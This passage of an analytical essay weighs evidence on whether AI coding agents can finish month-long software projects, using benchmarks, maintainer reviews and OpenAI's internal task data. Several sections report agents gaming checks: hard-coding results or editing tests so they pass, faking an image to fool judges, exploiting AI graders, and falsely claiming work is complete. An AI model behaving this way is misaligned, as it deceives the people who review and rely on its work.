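Three people then compare the two versions of each project. They decide by majority whether the agent's version satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the freelancer's version has a minor flaw, they forgive a similar one in the agent's. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

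In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for the model it is named after, or about 99 projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

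Some of the early rise came from better harnesses and bigger budgets. An average run cost $2.34 in the original test. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 with Fable 5, and gave the agents more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, until it approved the work or the money ran out. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to explain this way, since Anthropic lists both in the same table.

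Most of the projects are much shorter than a month. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, but half took 11.5 hours or less, and the longest took 450. Most of them also aren't software. Only three of the 23 categories come under Upwork's heading for software: web development, game development, and web and mobile design. Many of the others are videos, 3D models, graphics or architectural drawings. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development (the parts of an application that users don't see) and desktop and mobile applications because the judges couldn't easily examine them in a browser.

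The Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took freelancers longer. The agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a musician can do quickly, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. A success rate of 41.3% therefore can't be converted into a time horizon or a chance of completing a month of software work.

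The judging may also become too lenient as the agents improve. In 2025, judges had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11 on average. That was enough when the agents made obvious mistakes, such as delivering an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. But a judge clicking through a booking application probably wouldn't make two bookings at the same instant, and so would miss a bug that appears only then. Mazeika and colleagues expect that judges will need more time as the work gets better.

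Software can't yet replace human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human judgments of older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D bathroom design, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

The main limitation for someone who wants an MVP is that these briefs are complete. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that required talking to the client, checked that each brief contained everything necessary and told the agents not to ask questions. A client who can write such a brief has already made many of the product decisions. For example, the brief for a web game in which players merge falling objects specifies where the score appears, which events make a sound and how large the files may be.

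Agents do less well on some work that comes straight from an employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Products that people use

OpenAI has used agents to build a product that hundreds of its employees have used. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team of three engineers started in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that no person would write any code. Five months later the team had grown to seven, and Codex had written about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. A few outsiders were also testing the product, although Lopopolo doesn't say what it does.

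An engineer typically chose what to work on, divided it into pieces and described one of them to Codex. Codex wrote the code, had other agents review it and revised it until they approved it. The engineers could review the result but didn't have to. If Codex failed, they worked out which tool, rule or piece of documentation it lacked and had Codex add it. They also turned users' comments into requirements and checked whether the product met them.

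Checking Codex's work soon took up too much of the team's time, so they enabled Codex to start the application, click through it and read its logs. They also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, because Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones. Later they wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents regularly look for violations. A person could approve most of the resulting fixes in under a minute.

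By February 2026, a single instruction was enough for Codex to reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, record another video showing that the fix worked, and merge the change. It asked for human help only when something required judgement. Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on how the team had set up the repository, and that nobody knows whether the design of a program built this way will stay coherent over several years.

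The team merged about 1,500 changes, at an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. That implies about 430 engineer-days, or roughly 20 working months. OpenAI estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, which would mean the engineers spent about two days on each month's worth of manual work.

The estimate is probably too high. It implies that engineers would have written about 29 lines an hour by hand, while Sumner's estimate for the Bun port was 89. At that rate, the agents made the engineers only about three times as fast. But a port requires no decisions about what the product should do, so the true speedup could well be between the two figures. A one-month project would also gain less, because the team worked slowly at first while it built the tools and rules that Codex needed.

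This product was large enough, and people used it, but the agents didn't build it on their own. A commentary on the software author Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and needn't eliminate it. At OpenAI, human input mattered mainly in choosing the work and judging the result, two parts of an MVP that a brief can't completely settle.

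*From specification to production* (Kartik, 2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how agents turned requirements in ordinary language into a business platform ready for real use in four weeks. Like Salesforce's 13 days, this is elapsed time and doesn't show how much people worked. Somebody also had to decide what the platform was for and write the requirements before the agents could start.

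Thoughtworks allows more time than that in the standard plan it offers with its AI development platform. *Fast start, strong finish* sets aside three days to agree on the idea, three weeks to build a prototype and three months to get an MVP into use. Thoughtworks' MVP is a sturdier product than the smallest one that users can judge. Still, even a company that sells AI-assisted development expects turning a prototype into a usable product to take much longer than building the prototype.

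### What a clinic's brief leaves open

Suppose the dental company gives an agent this brief: "When a patient cancels, offer the appointment to people on the waiting list by text message. They should be able to accept with one tap. Receptionists should be able to see what is happening." It's clear enough that an engineer could start work the same day, but it leaves a lot of decisions open:

| Decision | Who can make it | Reason |
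|---|---|---|
| Which database and framework to use | The agent | Patients won't notice, and tests can show whether it works |
| What happens if two patients accept at once | The agent | Only one can have the appointment, and a test can send both replies together |
| How long a patient has to reply | The agent, for now | Any sensible time will do until real patients reply |
| Whether one waiting list can cover several clinics | The company | It depends on which customers the company hopes to win |
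| Who gets the first offer | The clinic | It has to weigh medical need against time spent waiting |
| What the message may reveal about the treatment | The clinic, with legal advice | Someone else may read the patient's phone, and the clinic is responsible |
| How many extra appointments would make the app worth continuing | The company | It is the company's money |
| Whether patients answer the messages | Patients | Nobody knows until they try |

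The agent could make the first two decisions better than most clinic managers, if it avoids the mistakes in the Calendly clones. Double-booking would be a bigger danger here than in an ordinary booking system, because if the app offers one appointment to ten patients at once, several may try to accept it.

Other decisions need only a minute of a person's time. A receptionist, for example, could say whether a patient who accepts an earlier appointment gives up the later one. If the agent guesses, the damage depends on how hard the guess is to undo. The company can correct a wrong time limit for replies on a settings page. But if the agent assumes that every patient belongs to one clinic and the company later wants to share patients between clinics, much of the database may have to change.

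So the agent should probably list the open decisions before it starts, suggest an answer to each and let the company correct them. Sumner did something similar in the three hours of discussion before the Bun port. These answers would be part of the assignment, so they wouldn't count as interventions. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* quotes Tom Pritchard, an engineer at Shopify, on using Claude Fable 5.2 this way. He says that after a few exchanges to refine a loose idea, he can almost always tell the model to go ahead and trust it to finish with little help. The quotation comes from the model's launch, and in this account a person still brings the idea and approves the plan.

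Discussion beforehand can't settle how patients will behave. Suppose a patient cancels a 2 p.m. appointment at 9 a.m., and the app offers the slot to one person at a time. If each person has an hour to reply, the app can ask five people. If each has a 20% chance of accepting, it fills the appointment 67% of the time. With half an hour each, it can ask ten people and fill the appointment 89% of the time, as long as the chance stays at 20%. But if the shorter deadline lowers that chance to 10%, the app fills the appointment 65% of the time, slightly less often than with the longer deadline.

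A more capable model couldn't work out the right deadline from the brief, because the answer depends on a number nobody has measured. But once the app was running, an agent could take over this part of deciding what to build if the company let it try both deadlines on real patients, compare the results and change the setting itself.

An agent might build the whole app in two days, but it would still have to wait for patients to cancel appointments before there were any results. Suppose three clinics try the app and each has ten cancellations a week, for a total of 60 after two weeks. The receptionists used to fill 30% of cancelled appointments by phone, and the app fills 45%. With so few cases, the app's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 58%, so the company could only just conclude that the app was an improvement.

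## Work that passes tests and work that people accept

Suppose the dental company's agent changes the booking system so that patients stop getting reminders for appointments they have cancelled. Running the tests shows within minutes whether the change works. A maintainer might take half an hour to read it and decide whether to merge it. It could take years to find out whether the code stays easy to change. Most benchmark scores depend only on the tests, so they don't measure whether a maintainer would accept the work or whether the code would stay easy to change.

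### What maintainers reject

In a March study by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush asked maintainers to judge code that had already passed its tests. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects to which Kwa and colleagues had also applied their method. The Decoder points out that AI companies regularly cite their scores on this benchmark as a sign of progress.

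Four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes that agents had made to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The agents ran on GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they rarely did.

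The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted it or asked for revisions, as they would in their own project, and gave a reason. Because such decisions vary, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore counts 68% as a perfect score, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its changes.

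Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, a model's merge score was 24 percentage points below its test score. "About half" is a rough figure because the baseline comes from only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rejection rate for the agents' passing changes between about a third and just over half.

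Some rejections were for wordy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change didn't solve the problem or broke something else and the tests missed it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. A company can often deal with complaints about style by adding a rule to the agent's instructions, as Salesforce's team did, but it usually needs better tests to catch faults that the current ones miss.

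METR doesn't conclude that agents can't pass review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions would probably have prevented many of the rejections. This is a fair defence of the agents as assistants, but a maintainer's comments would count as an intervention, so one attempt without feedback is the right test of whether an agent can deliver work on its own.

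The models are now more than a year old, and the study's data can't establish whether the gap is closing. Merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge scores rose faster than test scores.

The changes were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, whereas a month of work at 100 lines an hour would be 16,700 lines, about a thousand times as much. METR had earlier found a drop when people judged the work as a whole, which it calls holistic scoring, on harder tasks whose human versions averaged over 500 lines. But that comparison covered only one model and 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the work. The two studies are too different to tell whether larger changes get rejected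 more often.

### What rejection does to a time horizon

METR's time horizons come from automatic scores, so a horizon for accepted work would be shorter. Suppose an agent passes the tests on a task of length *t* with probability *p*(*t*), and maintainers reject a share *r* of the work that passes. The chance that they accept the agent's work is

$$A(t) = (1-r)\,p(t)$$

The table applies this to an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's curve, with *β* equal to 1.

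| Share of passing work that maintainers reject | 50% horizon for accepted work | 80% horizon for accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 32 hours | 5 hours |
| 25% | 20 hours | None |
| 45% | 4 hours | None |

If maintainers reject a quarter of the work that passes tests, they accept at most 75% of tasks of any length, so the agent has no 80% horizon. If they reject 45%, which is close to what METR found, the 50% horizon shrinks to a tenth of its original length.

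The rejected share probably varies with task length and may well be lower for newer models. Still, the calculation shows one way METR's horizons could be accurate for work that passes tests but far too long for work that people accept. The difference would matter less if the agent could fix most rejected work after a single comment.

### How agent-written code ages

OpenAI began its million-line product in August 2025, so even one of the earliest large programs written entirely by agents is little more than a year old. Researchers have had to study maintainability over shorter periods, by measuring how well an agent can build on another agent's code.

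In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan (2026) had agents make successive changes to the same repository. An agent attempted each later task twice, once starting from the code human developers had written up to that point and once from the code its own earlier changes had produced. The task and the tests were the same both times, so any difference came from the starting code.

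Across 1,996 such pairs, the share of tasks agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, and it was lower for all ten combinations of coding system and model. The main reason was that tests left failing by the agents' earlier changes still counted against them in the later tasks; the code itself wasn't much harder to work on.

At the dental company, an agent might add text reminders in March and cause the cancellation test to fail. In June it adds a waiting list correctly, but the cancellation test still fails, so the June change fails too. This is one of the easier problems to prevent, because the company can run all the old tests after every change and refuse to merge anything that breaks one. Carlini added this check near the end of the compiler project.

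*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that agents create extra maintenance work that compounds as others reuse or extend their code. It studied pairs of changes in which an agent made the second change on top of a first one written by either an agent or a person. The usual static metrics, which are calculated without running the code, generally didn't explain the differences, so a company can't rely on good scores as proof that agent-written code will be easy to maintain.

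Pan's explanation is more encouraging, because failing tests are easier to spot than design faults. But in both studies, agents maintained the code. An agent can easily change the same date format in 500 places, while a person would need an afternoon and probably miss a few. That difference may not matter much if agents do all the future maintenance, but if the dental company's own engineer has to take over, these studies probably understate how much work the maintenance will take.

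### Cheating and false reports of completion

An agent can also make a test pass without doing the work. Suppose a test books a slot on March 3, cancels the booking and checks that the slot is free again. The agent could write code that frees slots only on March 3, or change the test so that it always passes. A maintainer who reads the code would notice either trick, but the test results would be the same as for a real fix.

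Training may explain why agents take shortcuts to pass tests, because reinforcement learning also strengthens shortcuts that the designers of the score failed to rule out. Longer tasks make the problem worse, because honest work gets harder while a shortcut may stay just as easy.

According to METR, at least 16% of successes on long tasks were illegitimate. If that rate applied to a company's agent that passed the tests on half of its projects, the agent would have completed at most 42% of its projects legitimately. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people examine the flagged runs. A company with one engineer is unlikely to check as thoroughly.

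Adding an AI reviewer may only give the agent something else to exploit. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with a result from the Center for AI Safety, whose AI judge gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the success rate that human judges did.

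An agent that isn't cheating can still wrongly report that it has finished. In Factory's test, the single agent judged its version of gdal done when it had overlooked most of the features. A list of everything the program has to do would expose that kind of failure, but catching cheating requires tests that the agent can't see or change. The dental company would need both for its migration.

### OpenAI's record of ordinary work

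The jobs people give agents are better evidence of what agents can do at work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on researchers' tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The kind of task made a larger difference than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those writing code that runs models for users. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths of task in October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. In broader categories, TechRadar lists 69% for communication,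 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The low figures matter most for the dental company, because writing code that serves models and building training environments are the closest of these tasks to ordinary software engineering. An agent's mistakes on these tasks can also waste a great deal of computing at companies like OpenAI, so researchers there may be strict about what counts as success.

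OpenAI's September report describes using an AI agent to classify the sessions in which researchers gave work to coding agents. The classifier estimated whether the coding agent had succeeded and how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI didn't time anyone doing these tasks. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

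Leaving out uncertain outcomes could have a large effect on the measured success rate. Suppose researchers assign 100 tasks, the outcome of 30 is unclear, and agents succeed at 32 of the other 70, or 46%. The true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Errors in the estimated human times could also put tasks in the wrong length group.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who corrects an agent halfway through may be very happy with the result, but the agent didn't complete the task by itself.

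That may be why researchers value agents that so often fail on their own. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Researchers also complained of "AI slop", poor work that someone has to check closely before using it on a larger scale.

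### Naam's case against the horizon charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Todd's method of converting capability scores into time horizons would predict 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the horizons Naam calculates by a factor of more than 100.

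Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continued, agents would take far longer to reach a one-month horizon than the chart suggests. Naam accepts that the charts may correctly describe performance on benchmarks, but objects to using them to describe real work.

In a January note, METR explains that AI companies can turn anything that can be scored automatically into a training exercise, and that they train models extensively on such exercises. To make scored tasks that didn't overestimate real performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do. In an essay on why AI hasn't automated more work, Epoch AI noted that models could already do many hour-long tasks, yet people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour.

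There are three main replies to Naam. First, the tasks differ in content and in how people measure their length. Second, researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so their success rates aren't comparable with scores on a fixed benchmark. Third, success at OpenAI rose quickly between March and October, which is hard to reconcile with slow progress.

### Which replies the data can test

Much of the gap could come from whose time is being measured. METR's hours are based on people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges estimates that an expert could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long tasks would take the company's own experienced researchers, dividing by ten would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4 times. At the doubling times in METR's data, agents would close the remaining gaps in roughly 6 to 14 months. But OpenAI's published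 figures aren't enough to determine whether ten is the right number. That would require timing contractors who don't know OpenAI's code on a sample of its tasks.

Success rates varied widely between monitoring training runs and writing code, which confirms that the content of a task matters. Vague assignments may also explain why 80% is such a demanding threshold for ordinary work. If one in five assignments were too vague for anyone to complete, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%, however short the tasks were. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for vague or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, and found that this didn't change the overall conclusions. The size of that adjustment is uncertain, though, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to it.

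Selective delegation could bias the figures in either direction. Researchers might give agents the tasks that seem easiest for AI, or they might try hopeless ones because an attempt takes little effort. As models improve, researchers may also hand over harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

Overall success can also rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose their success rates stay fixed at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for coding tasks. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the work, with coding making up the rest, overall success would rise from 30% to 47%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the reported rise. Its September report found notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November, but also more delegation of longer and higher-level tasks.

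OpenAI could test this by running the March and October models on the same sample of real tasks, or by publishing success rates for both months, broken down by kind and length of task. Without either, we can't tell how much of the rise came from better agents. Some of it probably did, since success doubled in one length group and nearly tripled in the other while horizons on fixed benchmarks were also growing.

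The speed of that rise is easier to check. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, we can fit METR's curve to the two October success rates, and do the same for March.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's adjusted estimate. The 50% horizon grew at a rate within the range of METR's doubling times, but the 80% horizon hardly grew, so both sides can cite the same data. Success rose more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. This is encouraging for long projects, but it limits the 80% horizon, which depends on very reliable work on short tasks.

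The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range that the calculation uses. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would only change from 2.2 to 2.3 hours. Naam's estimate doesn't depend on just two points, because it draws on OpenAI's charts, which cover several task lengths. Even so, a slow-growing 80% horizon is weak evidence that progress on longer tasks is slow.

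Naam is right that METR's chart is a poor guide to how often agents complete the work people give them today. But the data don't show that the chart is wrong about the tasks it measures, or that agents' ability on real work is growing much more slowly.

### From a day to a month

The longest tasks in OpenAI's grouping take up to eight hours, and a working month is 21 times as long. Extending the October curve that far gives an agent about a 5% chance of completing a month-long task alone, compared with 0.5% on the March curve. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, the October chance would be practically zero. Agents have done better than a constant rate predicts on tasks of two to eight hours, but nobody knows whether that holds for tasks lasting several weeks.

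If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months from 2.2 hours, it would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2029, at least a year later than the dates projected from METR's 16-hour starting point. But if each of those researcher hours equaled ten contractor hours, the starting point would be 22 hours and agents would reach a contractor's month around the end of 2027, nearly a year and a half earlier.

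METR tests agents on longer tasks than OpenAI does, but it scores them automatically, so its results don't show whether people would accept the work. OpenAI tests agents on real assignments, but these take at most a day. Even together, the two sets of results don't show how agents would do on a month-long project that people have to judge.

A software engineer's review on emptysqua.re of METR's paper suggests that the most important question about a month-long task is whether it has a test oracle, a way to determine whether the output is correct. The reviewer was confident that within five years models would succeed at half of the tasks that have one. The dental company's migration has one, so benchmark results are at least relevant to it, provided someone checks for cheating and reads the code. For the waiting-list app, the low success rates on researchers' coding tasks are a more useful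 warning, though the subject matter differs.

More direct evidence wouldn't have to be very expensive. Suppose 20 companies each gave an agent a different month-long project and had their own maintainers judge the result. At the dental company's prices of $1,000 for a run and $5,000 for a review, the trial would cost $120,000. OpenAI's median researcher uses that much in agents, at list prices, every 50 days. The trial would measure success on real months of work, though imprecisely. If maintainers accepted 10 of the 20 results, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.
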